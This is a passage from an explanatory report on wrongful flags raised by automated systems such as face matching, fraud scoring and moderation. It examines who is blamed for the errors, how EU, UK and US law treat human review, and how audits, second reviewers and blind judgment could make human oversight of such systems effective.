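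|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byron Long, B&M | The worker who reported a theft, and the companies that required no second check | The worker | Long | B&M and Facewatch, to the data protection regulator |
| Warren Rajah, Sainsbury's | Staff who approached the wrong man | The staff | Rajah | Sainsbury's, to Rajah and the press |
| Rite Aid | The software, and the company that failed to test it | The company | Customers, and later the company, through a five-year ban | The company, to the Federal Trade Commission |
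| Taki Allen, Baltimore County | The software, its supplier's reviewers, and the school in handling the cancelled alert | Nobody in particular | Allen | The school district, to local politicians |
| Citizen's arson accusation | The chief executive | The company and its chief executive | The man it named | The company, to the press |
| "Mark" and Google | The software and Google's reviewers | Mark | Mark | Mark, to the police |
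| MiDAS, Michigan | The program, and investigators who repeated its mistakes | Claimants, and later the state agency | Claimants, and later the state, through refunds | The agency, in court |
| Angela Lipps, Fargo | Detectives who relied on a face match | Lipps, and later the police | Lipps | The city and a detective, in a lawsuit that has not been decided |
| Uber, Arizona | The software, the company and the safety driver | Mainly the driver | The woman who died, and the driver, through a conviction | The driver, to a criminal court |

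The Rite Aid entry follows the Federal Trade Commission's account, which the company disputed.

The person with the least control over the system always suffered some of the consequences, and often the most. Who took the blame depended more on who investigated. When a retailer gave the explanation, it attributed the error to its staff. When a regulator or a court got involved, as in Michigan and the Rite Aid case, it also examined the organisation's choices. But these cases all became public, so people whom nobody believed are probably missing from them.

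Unpaid crowds also escape blame almost entirely. After social media users accused men called Steve Grove of killing Renee Good, no regulator or employer could ask each user for an explanation. The case fails Bovens's test at the first step, because scattered strangers don't have to answer to any forum.

### When the worker really was at fault

Not every enforcer who takes the blame is a scapegoat. The staff who ejected Rajah had received a correct alert and could have checked more carefully whom it was about. The B&M worker who reported Long had much better access to the facts than anyone who acted on the report later. Blaming only the system in these cases would ignore choices the workers were free to make.

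Thompson's strongest argument against excusing individuals is that it gives them less reason to take care. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for deliberately not blaming anyone by name. One of its chairmen later explained that a list of culprits would have split the commission and dominated the news. Thompson understands this reasoning but thinks the omission made the report a poorer guide for future officials. An enforcer who knows that any mistake will be blamed on the system may have less reason to double-check the next alert.

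In research that De-Arteaga and colleagues reviewed, people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias. But a shop that punishes its staff only for missing thieves will teach them to stop more people.

Blaming a worker doesn't make anyone else less responsible, either. The worker who reported Long can be fully responsible for a false accusation while B&M and Facewatch are responsible for letting it take effect unchecked. Suspending the worker did not require anyone to explain why a single report had been enough for the accusation to take effect.

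## Who is answerable in law, and what counts as human review?

The law determines who is responsible, regardless of whom a company blames. In Europe, responsibility depends partly on whether a person really made the decision, because stricter rules apply when software made it alone.

### The European rule against fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

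Two rulings from 2023 made it harder to avoid the rule by putting a person somewhere in the process and arguing that the decision is no longer "solely" automated.

The first concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

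In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score could itself be the decision, reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA did this automatically. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low, so the score significantly affected the applicant. On a narrower reading, only the bank would have had a duty to explain the score to her, and it lacked the information to do so. SCHUFA could have explained the score but would have had no duty to.

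A shopper can be stuck in the same way between a supermarket and the company that supplies its alerts. If shop staff ejected nearly everyone the software flagged, a court in the EU might treat the alert as the decision. But the ruling leaves open how closely people must follow a score before the score counts as the decision. The argument would be much weaker in the New Zealand supermarket trial, where staff did not confirm 31% of alerts. A supplier with its own human reviewers could also argue that its alerts are not solely automated, and a court would then have to examine what those reviewers do.

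### The Uber drivers and the team in Kraków

The second ruling did examine the reviewers' work. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and employees on a risk team then looked at the case. Their instructions were to consider other facts as well as the software's information.

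In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted this as meaningful human intervention, partly because two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Its reasons were practical:

- Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome.
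- It had not shown what qualifications or knowledge they had. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that they worked remotely, in Kraków, Poland.
- The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side.

The court concluded that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court, 2023). The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible. Formally, all four drivers had the same two-person check, but the fourth also had a chance to give Uber information the software didn't have.

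Uber lost because it could not show what its employees had contributed. The court did not find that the three drivers were innocent, or that the employees had never looked at the drivers' files. Uber replied that it had "robust processes", including meaningful human review, and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records that the company incurred €584,000 in penalties in October 2023 for failing to comply.

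The appeal court also rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding all information about its fraud checks, but it limited the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) criticises that limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. Under the Dutch reading, a company that adds a genuine reviewer may no longer have to explain its algorithm, even if the reviewer relies heavily on it.

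In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, calls it the second-largest penalty ever under European privacy law. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the regulator found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions* reports that the company denies ever automating permanent removals and says suspensions were usually brief.

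### Britain's test of "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but replaced Article 22 through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. Since 5 February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated in Britain if "there is no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful".

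Failing the test now has milder consequences than under the EU rule. An organisation may usually let software decide alone if it tells people about the decision, lets them comment on and contest it, and gives them access to a human. The data protection regulator, the ICO, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

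Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, including face templates used to identify people. If software alone banned a shopper because of a face match, and the ban counted as significant, the shop would need the shopper's explicit consent or a narrow public-interest justification. Retailers therefore have a legal reason, as well as a public relations one, to insist that their staff make the decision.

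The Act sets different standards for the police and intelligence services. Police can skip the usual safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect about the decision would harm an investigation, but a person must then meaningfully reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. For the intelligence services, a decision is not "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". An officer who approves every flag without reading it still has that opportunity. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on whether a particular arrangement counts as meaningful human involvement.

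The ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the basic expectation is that a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, adds that human review should be timely, competent and "more than a token gesture".

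A shop worker who can dismiss an alert formally has the necessary authority, but can rarely check the accusation behind it. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) found evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

### What the EU AI Act requires of suppliers and deployers

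Data protection law mostly tests human review after someone has challenged a decision. The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties that apply beforehand, but only for uses of AI it classes as high-risk.

Article 14 mainly applies to suppliers, which the Act calls providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Suppliers must also help that person stay aware of automation bias, an unusual requirement in a law.

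Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A supermarket could not meet these duties by sending alerts to whichever employee was on shift.

Systems that identify people at a distance, such as live face matching, need an extra check. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police and for border, migration and asylum authorities if it would be disproportionate. The check might have helped Warren Rajah, because three Sainsbury's workers approached him but apparently only one compared the pictures. It would not have helped Byron Long, because the system had correctly matched him to a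 false entry.

Most of the cases described so far happened in Britain or the United States, where the Act generally doesn't apply. The table shows how it would treat similar systems in the EU.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Live face matching in shops | Yes | It identifies people at a distance |
| Software that helps decide whether to dismiss workers | Yes | Employment decisions are on the list |
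| Risk scores a public authority uses to cut or reclaim benefits | Usually | Access to essential benefits is on the list |
| Credit scores | Yes | Creditworthiness is on the list |
| Bank software that detects fraud | No | The credit category expressly excludes it |
| Social media moderation | No | It is not on the list |
| Gun detection in schools | Probably not | The education category covers things like admissions, grading and cheating in tests |
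| Crime-alert apps | Probably not | No category clearly fits |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act would not normally require human oversight of some systems with serious effects, such as moderation software, which restricts hundreds of millions of posts, and gun-detection software, whose false alarms can bring armed police to a school. Classifying a system as high-risk also doesn't make it lawful. In 2021 Spain's data protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over a face-matching system.

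The oversight duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses marked "yes" or "usually" in the table, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The duties generally don't cover a private company's system that is on the market before the deadline until its design changes significantly. The Act's ban on most live face recognition by police in public places is separate and has applied since February 2025.

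The final Act also gives anyone significantly affected by a decision based on most kinds of high-risk system the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role, even if a person made the decision. Metikoš had found this right missing from the draft.

### Appeals against moderation

Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires social networks to decide users' complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Lawyers disagree about whether a person has to look at each complaint.

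In *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue that the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't require a person to review every complaint. They point to an explanatory passage in the law under which complaint systems, rather than individual complaints, must be subject to human review. They also think that if every complaint had to be checked, badly paid moderators would hurriedly approve the software's decisions. They want a smaller, better-trained staff to study representative samples of decisions and correct the software. They think people who lose an entire account should still be able to speak to a person.

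The Colombian police cartoon supports part of their argument because it stayed in Meta's image bank despite 210 successful appeals. But Article 20 itself supports them less than the explanatory passage does, because the phrase "not solely" applies to the decisions themselves. A quarterly check of a sample does not help a user whose complaint was rejected by software.

The practical objection may also be weaker than it sounds. Users in the EU contested 165 million moderation decisions in the law's first two years. Spending one minute on each would take 2.75 million hours, or between 800 and 900 full-time reviewers across all platforms. Spending ten minutes on each would take more than 8,000 reviewers. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's worldwide force at 15,000 moderators. The cost would be substantial, and more people might appeal if appeals worked better, but large platforms could afford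 to have a person look at many more complaints. This estimate does not address whether a one-minute look would be worth having.

### Suing in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, although Crootof and colleagues cite a count of more than forty government policies that require human oversight of algorithms. People harmed by a flag usually have to rely on older legal claims, and if the defendant is an online service, they first have to overcome the immunity in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

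Section 230, a US law passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user falsely calls a neighbour a thief, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Courts have also applied the law to decisions to remove posts and close accounts, which makes it hard for people to sue over a wrongful ban.

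The protection doesn't cover content that a service is responsible, even in part, for creating or developing. In 2008, a federal appeals court held that the flat-sharing site Roommates.com could lose immunity for content if it had materially contributed to what made that content unlawful.

When the crime-alert app CrimeRadar turned "Shop with a Cop" into "shot with a cop", no police officer or user had supplied the false part. The company could argue that its software only summarises what others say, much as a search engine shows extracts from websites. That defence is reasonable when the software accurately summarises a caller's mistaken report, but much weaker when the software introduces the mistake. Citizen's accusation of arson is an easier case, since the company made it on its own livestream. Courts have not yet settled how Section 230 applies to text written by AI.

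Even without immunity, the company would have defences. A private person who sues for *defamation* generally has to show that the company published a false statement of fact about them that harmed their reputation, and that it was at least negligent. An alert that gives only a time and place might not identify anyone, though neighbours may know who was there.

The radio host Mark Walters lost a case of this kind against OpenAI in 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The Georgia court noted that the journalist had not believed it and that OpenAI had warned users about errors. It found no proof of negligence or damage. A crime alert is more dangerous in one respect, because the app presents it as news to people who may act on it immediately.

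*Negligence* claims can cover conduct that involves no publication. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. A supplier might argue that the real cause was the shop worker's decision to confront a customer, but that argument is weak if everyone expected the worker to respond to an alert by confronting people. The kind of harm is often a bigger obstacle, because courts are cautious about compensating distress or lost income when nobody has been physically injured.

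If staff wrongly detain a customer, the customer can sue for false imprisonment. Most states let shopkeepers detain someone they reasonably suspect of theft, as long as the detention is brief and reasonable, so the case may depend on whether an alert alone is enough for reasonable suspicion. An alert from a system that is usually wrong shouldn't be enough, but the customer would need the shop's error records to prove that the system is usually wrong.

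Claims against the police follow different rules. A city is liable under federal civil rights law only if its own policy, custom or inadequate training caused the violation, which helps explain why Angela Lipps criticises Fargo's training in her lawsuit. The detective may claim immunity if the law was not clearly established at the time. The warrant rulings on files reported to the police limit what officers may search but provide no compensation. The father who photographed his son for a doctor would also struggle to sue Google over its report, because federal law protects companies that make such reports unless they acted with malice or committed certain other serious misconduct.

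Consumer protection law avoids some of these problems. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a practice that causes substantial injury if consumers can't reasonably avoid it and its benefits don't outweigh the harm. It used this power against Rite Aid. But the commission chooses its cases, and individuals can't sue under its main statute. Many state laws do allow private claims. Illinois lets people sue a company that collects their face data without written consent, whether or not the company matched them correctly.

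### Harms and people the rules miss

Product liability law lets an injured person hold a supplier responsible without proving negligence. New EU rules expressly treat software as a product and apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. But they compensate only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. A false accusation in front of other customers qualifies only if it makes the person ill. Lost income, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't qualify on their own. The European Commission proposed a separate law on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

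Data protection law fills part of this gap in Europe. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, people can claim for distress as well as financial loss if an organisation harmed them by breaking the rules. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the harm need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. If a retailer and a supplier are both responsible for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from either, and the two companies can then divide the bill between themselves. This partly solves the problem of many hands, but the claimant still has to prove a breach, and the payment may be smaller than the cost of a lawyer.

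Responsibility is harder to assign when a contractor makes the mistake. Employers generally answer for what their employees do at work, but American law often treats independent contractors as responsible for their own mistakes. The federal government lets people sue it for some wrongs by its employees, but not for wrongs by its contractors. If one of the contractors the immigration service pays to check addresses confirms the wrong house and officers raid it, the family might have to sue the government over the raid and the contractor over the address. The contractor could then say that it followed the government's instructions. Even a claim over the raid alone is uncertain. In 2025 the Supreme Court revived a lawsuit by an Atlanta family whose home the FBI had raided by mistake, but it left a lower court to decide whether an exception for officials' discretionary choices blocked the claim.

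Volunteers are under even less control. The AI Act's training duties apply to people whom a deployer assigns to oversee a system, so they don't cover a stranger who sees an alert and decides to follow someone. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, but the EU's Court of Justice has held that publishing information about people on an open website is not purely personal. A neighbour who posts an accusation publicly could therefore have legal duties, but regulators seldom pursue individuals over a single post.

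In the United States, Section 230 protects users as well as companies, so people who only reposted the claim that Steve Grove had killed Renee Good can argue that someone else provided it. Either man they targeted would have a stronger case against whoever first attached the name to the picture, if he could identify that person.

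## What would make a human check worth relying on?

A legal duty to provide human review protects people only if the review works. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do the supervising the policies expect. Second, the promise of supervision makes faulty software look acceptable, because a person is supposed to catch its mistakes. When a mistake gets through, the agency and the supplier can blame that person.

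Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before using an algorithm, the agency would have to explain in writing why it suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. It could go ahead only after public review and democratic approval. The approval stage doesn't transfer easily to private companies because they have no electorate, but a regulator could still ask a retailer for the same evidence.

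### What the person is there to do

Nobody can test whether oversight works without knowing what it is for. Crootof and colleagues list nine jobs a human in the loop might have. Some of the requirements in the last column come from their paper, and the rest follow from the jobs themselves.

| Job | What the person does | What the job requires |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fixes errors, bias and cases that the rule doesn't fit | Power to change the result |
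| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system when it fails | A working override, and the skill to use it |
| Justification | Gives reasons for the decision | Insight into how the program reached it |
| Dignity | Treats the affected person as more than a set of data | Contact with that person |
| Accountability | Bears legal or moral responsibility | To be fair, power, information, judgement and time |
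| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about the risk | Presence |
| Friction | Slows the system down | Permission to be slow |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a human job in existence | Presence |
| Interface | Passes information between the system and its users | Ability to explain it |

One person can rarely do all of these. A reviewer corrects errors best if she has not heard the accusation first, but a person who protects dignity has to hear the customer's side. Adding friction delays the alert, which a shop wants before the suspect leaves. Someone who will take the blame for a missed thief has a reason to approve doubtful flags, which makes her worse at correcting errors.

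A shop worker who receives an alert is often expected to correct any error in the match, deal with the customer and take the blame. She can't justify a watchlist entry she didn't make. Crootof and colleagues therefore want lawmakers to state which job the human is meant to do, and a deployer could go further by giving conflicting jobs to different people.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Hiding the program's answer until the reviewer has recorded her own keeps it from becoming her starting point. Wrong advice can mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which wrong advice cut the share of mammograms that very experienced radiologists rated correctly from 82.3% to 45.5%.

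In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 86 people judge whether two photographs showed the same man, with advice from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time. In one condition, people saw the AI's answer next to the photographs. In another, they answered first, saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, and could then change their answers.

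Having people judge each case before seeing the AI's advice cut the share of all decisions in which they accepted wrong advice from 2.12% to 0.9%. But in another 1.92% of decisions, people had already made the same mistake as the AI, so they saw no disagreement that might make them look again. Overall accuracy was 93.17%, not significantly better than when people saw the advice immediately.

Some pairs of faces were hard for both people and the AI. Before seeing any advice, people misjudged about 11% of the pairs the AI got right and 26% of the pairs it got wrong. Hiding the AI's answer stops it from influencing the reviewer, but can't remove mistakes they would have shared anyway.

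The method did better with written advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, Yan (2026) randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers to three groups and asked them how they would handle classroom situations. When the AI's recommendation was misleading, trainees who answered before reading it had 1.9 times the odds of choosing the right plan and reason as those who read it first. When the recommendation was good, the difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out that answering first led to worse choices.

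A reviewer who can't see the program's score still knows that the program flagged every case in her queue. To hide which cases were flagged, the deployer would have to mix in cases that the program did not flag. If these made up half the queue, the reviewer's workload would double.

### A second reviewer

Suppose two people must both accept a flag, and each would pass half of the wrong ones, like the lenient reviewer in the earlier example. If their mistakes are independent, about 2,500 of the 9,990 wrong flags get through. If they always make the same mistakes, 4,995 get through, the same as with one reviewer. Requiring both to accept also loses some correct flags. If two independent reviewers each pass 95% of the 900 correct flags, about 812 get through, compared with 855 for one reviewer.

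Experiments on reviewing scientific papers suggest how much a second opinion adds. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Someone checking a theft report may likewise not notice that it leaves out the till footage. Litvak did not measure false positives, so pooling the systems may also have produced many groundless objections.

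A second person may add more to a check than a second AI. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. It reports that two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for two AI reviewers and 5.1% for a human and an AI.

A two-person check takes more labour. *FAST²* (2017) describes a method of screening research papers in which two people label every paper and a third settles any disagreement. A deployer could save work by sending the second reviewer only the flags that the first had accepted, which would be 5,850 of 10,890 in the lenient reviewer's case. But the second reviewer would then know the first one's answer. The two-person check in the New Zealand supermarkets probably worked partly because there were so few alerts to check.

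### Power and time to refuse

Letting people reject an AI's advice helps only if they do so mostly when the advice is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice 75% of the time, and people overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They rejected wrong advice in 9.7% of all trials and correct advice in 20.8%. Their final decisions were therefore right at most 64% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI's advice. More detailed displays of the advice did not help them tell good advice from bad.

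A reviewer needs evidence that could prove the flag wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people who oversaw an AI that wrote software. They felt confident while missing hidden faults, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault. If an AI flags a shopper for not paying, rereading the alert is a generic check, while watching the till footage could show that the shopper paid.

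Finding such evidence takes time. Spending two minutes on each of the 10,890 flags in the running example would take 363 hours. Ten minutes each would take 1,815 hours, about a year's work for one person. Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports Green's comment to the Financial Times that the people who oversee Google's software for policing Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule.

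*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the time allowed for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. If there isn't enough time for review, the paper proposes letting the software act within preset limits instead of sending the case to a person who can't check it in time. American railway rules already give designers some responsibility for making human oversight workable. Crootof and colleagues note that the makers of automatic train-stopping systems must give the operator adequate warning before she has to act, and prompt feedback about what the system did and why.

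Managers should also count it against a reviewer when she accepts a wrong flag, not just when she dismisses a correct one.

### Recalling an alert

Taki Allen's school district cancelled the alert about his crisp packet, but the principal still acted on it. To recall an alert reliably, a system needs a record of everyone who received it. It should replace the alert with the cancellation on every recipient's screen and prompt each of them to confirm that they have seen it. Someone should phone the principal if she doesn't confirm, and radio the police if they are on their way.

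Sending a link instead of a picture would help, because the sender can disable a link. An alert could also expire automatically once the customer has left the shop. Neither measure can delete screenshots or stop neighbours from remembering a name. Keeping a list of recipients creates another sensitive record. The case for recall rests on incidents like Allen's rather than on trials, so nobody knows how many wrongful approaches it would prevent.

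### Notice and appeals

The person accused often has the best evidence against a wrong flag, as Byron Long and Angela Lipps did. A useful notice states the allegation, the date and place, the evidence and how to challenge it.

Green objects that reviewing a decision afterwards leaves the work to someone it has already harmed. Notifying the person flagged before acting avoids that, but it also warns real offenders, who may destroy evidence or move money. An investigator could then delay the notice until a fixed date instead of withholding it for good. A shop may have a customer's face but not his name or address, so its staff could speak to him privately on his next visit and show him the evidence before deciding whether to exclude him.

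A successful appeal should correct both the decision and the entry that caused the mistake. The deployer would suspend the entry, find and reverse every other action that relied on it, and tell anyone who had received a copy of the entry. If the program learns from past decisions, the deployer also has to correct the training data.

Offenders could abuse this procedure by organising appeals to get an illegal image released. After a run of successful appeals, it is therefore safer to stop the automatic removals and send new matches to a person until someone has rechecked the entry, much as Meta's "circuit breaker" does.

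### One party answerable for the chain

Most of these remedies depend on cooperation between organisations, so somebody needs the authority to make all of them act. For example, a shop can't recall an alert from another retailer's phones, and a supplier can't watch footage that the shop has deleted.

*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, recommends recording who justifies an assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It also notes that oversight depends on which system outputs reach the reviewers, so recording the reviewers' qualifications is not enough. The deployer is usually the natural party to name, because it chose to use the system on people and can write duties into the supplier's contract.

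Crootof and colleagues mention a Connecticut law that requires companies to publish the name and number of a person who can handle complaints about "electronic self-help", such as remotely disabling a product over an unpaid bill. Such a contact would have helped Ian Clayton, who rang the number on a Facewatch poster and reached a recording. But a named person who can only take messages is another moral crumple zone. The contact would need to be able to see each partner's records, suspend a list entry and order compensation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* adds that the accountable owner should be separate from the team that builds or runs the system.

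Suppliers would probably charge more for such terms, and some deployers would decide the system was no longer worth the cost. The remedy also has little effect on crowds, whose actions nobody can answer for.

### An audit with planted flags

A deployer can't assume that a remedy from an experiment will work in its own queue. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. But the deployer can test its own reviewers.

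Suppose it collects 200 real flags from the program that later evidence proved false. It slips them into a reviewer's queue over several months and intercepts any she accepts before they reach an enforcer. She accepts 60.

acceptance rate = 60 ÷ 200 = 30%

standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 200) ≈ 3.2 percentage points

95% interval = 30% ± (1.96 × 3.2) ≈ 24% to 36%

The interval accounts for chance in the deployer's choice of 200 flags. In the running example, a reviewer who accepts 30% of the 9,990 wrong flags passes 2,997 of them. If she also passes 855 of the 900 right ones, precision is 855 ÷ 3,852, or 22%, so nearly four in five of the people she passes to the enforcer are innocent. At the two ends of the interval, precision would be 26% and 19%.

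The deployer should also plant some flags that it knows are right, because otherwise a reviewer who dismissed everything would get a perfect score. The false flags must come from the program's real mistakes, not from random pairs of strangers.

Airports have done something similar for years. Their scanners occasionally add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, record whether the screener notices it and give the screener immediate feedback. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these added images in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The images were shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years and appeared in 2.9% of bags. The screeners knew they were being monitored.

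About 100 images per screener were enough to compare groups, provided the images were not too easy. Scoring an individual reliably enough for the result to have consequences for them required more than 200 on average. So 200 planted flags can show a deployer roughly how well its check works, but may be too few to justify disciplining someone.

Screeners who did well on the planted images were also more likely to catch real items that testers tried to smuggle through. But they caught a smaller share of the real items than of the planted images, perhaps because some planted images look artificial. A deployer should therefore assume that its own audit overstates how often its reviewers catch real errors.

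The airport scores measure missed threats, whereas the audit described here measures how often people accept false ones. Buser and colleagues could not measure false alarms, but they explain that airports could by showing complete images of harmless bags.

### Where planting flags is wrong

Volunteers are much harder to audit this way. Someone who sees five alerts a month would need more than three years to see 200. The organiser could pool the results of many volunteers, but would learn little about any one of them from the average. Volunteers also don't work through a queue that someone controls, so a planted alert may be on a neighbourhood Facebook page before anyone can intercept it.

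Planting a false alert is unethical when the alert sends someone directly after a person. A shop worker might confront a customer who resembles the planted picture. A fake gun alert at a school could bring armed police to a child.

There are safer substitutes, each with a weakness:

- Enforcers can practise on photographs or staged scenes with consenting actors. They will know that it is an exercise and probably take more care than usual.
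- An auditor can take a random sample of past flags and compare them with evidence that the enforcer did not see, such as till footage or bank records. This measures real behaviour, but only after the harm, and only if someone kept the evidence.
- Several people can independently judge the same old cases. *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews* (2023) uses their disagreements to find confusing questions and reviewers who may be biased. In its example, the agreement rate for the whole group was only 0.47. The method needs no known answers, but it can't detect a mistake that everyone makes.

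For shops, the random sample is probably the most useful, because it can expose false list entries as well as false matches.

### Automate fully, or don't deploy

If software makes fewer mistakes alone than with a person checking it, the deployer could remove the person. The experiment in which people rejected twice as much good advice as bad supports doing so. The labour saved could also go toward better appeals.

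But the deployer has to compare the mistakes made with the reviewer to those made without her. The reviewer in the audit accepted 30% of wrong flags, which reduced the number of innocent people reaching the enforcer from 9,990 to 2,997. To replace her without harming more innocent people or catching fewer guilty ones, the software alone would have to flag no more than 0.3% of the innocent and at least 85.5% of the guilty. If it can do that on real cases, her check doesn't improve accuracy, though somebody would still have to explain decisions and hear appeals.

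The opposite answer is not to use the system at all. Green's proposal would require this of an agency that couldn't show that its oversight worked. At 22% precision, the enforcer acts against about 3.5 innocent people for every guilty one. That may be tolerable if the enforcer only sends a polite letter asking for a receipt, but it is much harder to defend if staff throw people out in front of other customers, and harder still if police arrive with guns drawn.

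Defenders of these systems can reply that people make mistakes without software too. Store detectives followed innocent customers long before shops had face matching, and few shops recorded how often. A fair trial would measure mistakes under both the old practice and the new one, and count how many shops each mistake affects, because a detective's hunch, unlike an entry on a shared watchlist, usually affects a customer in only one shop.
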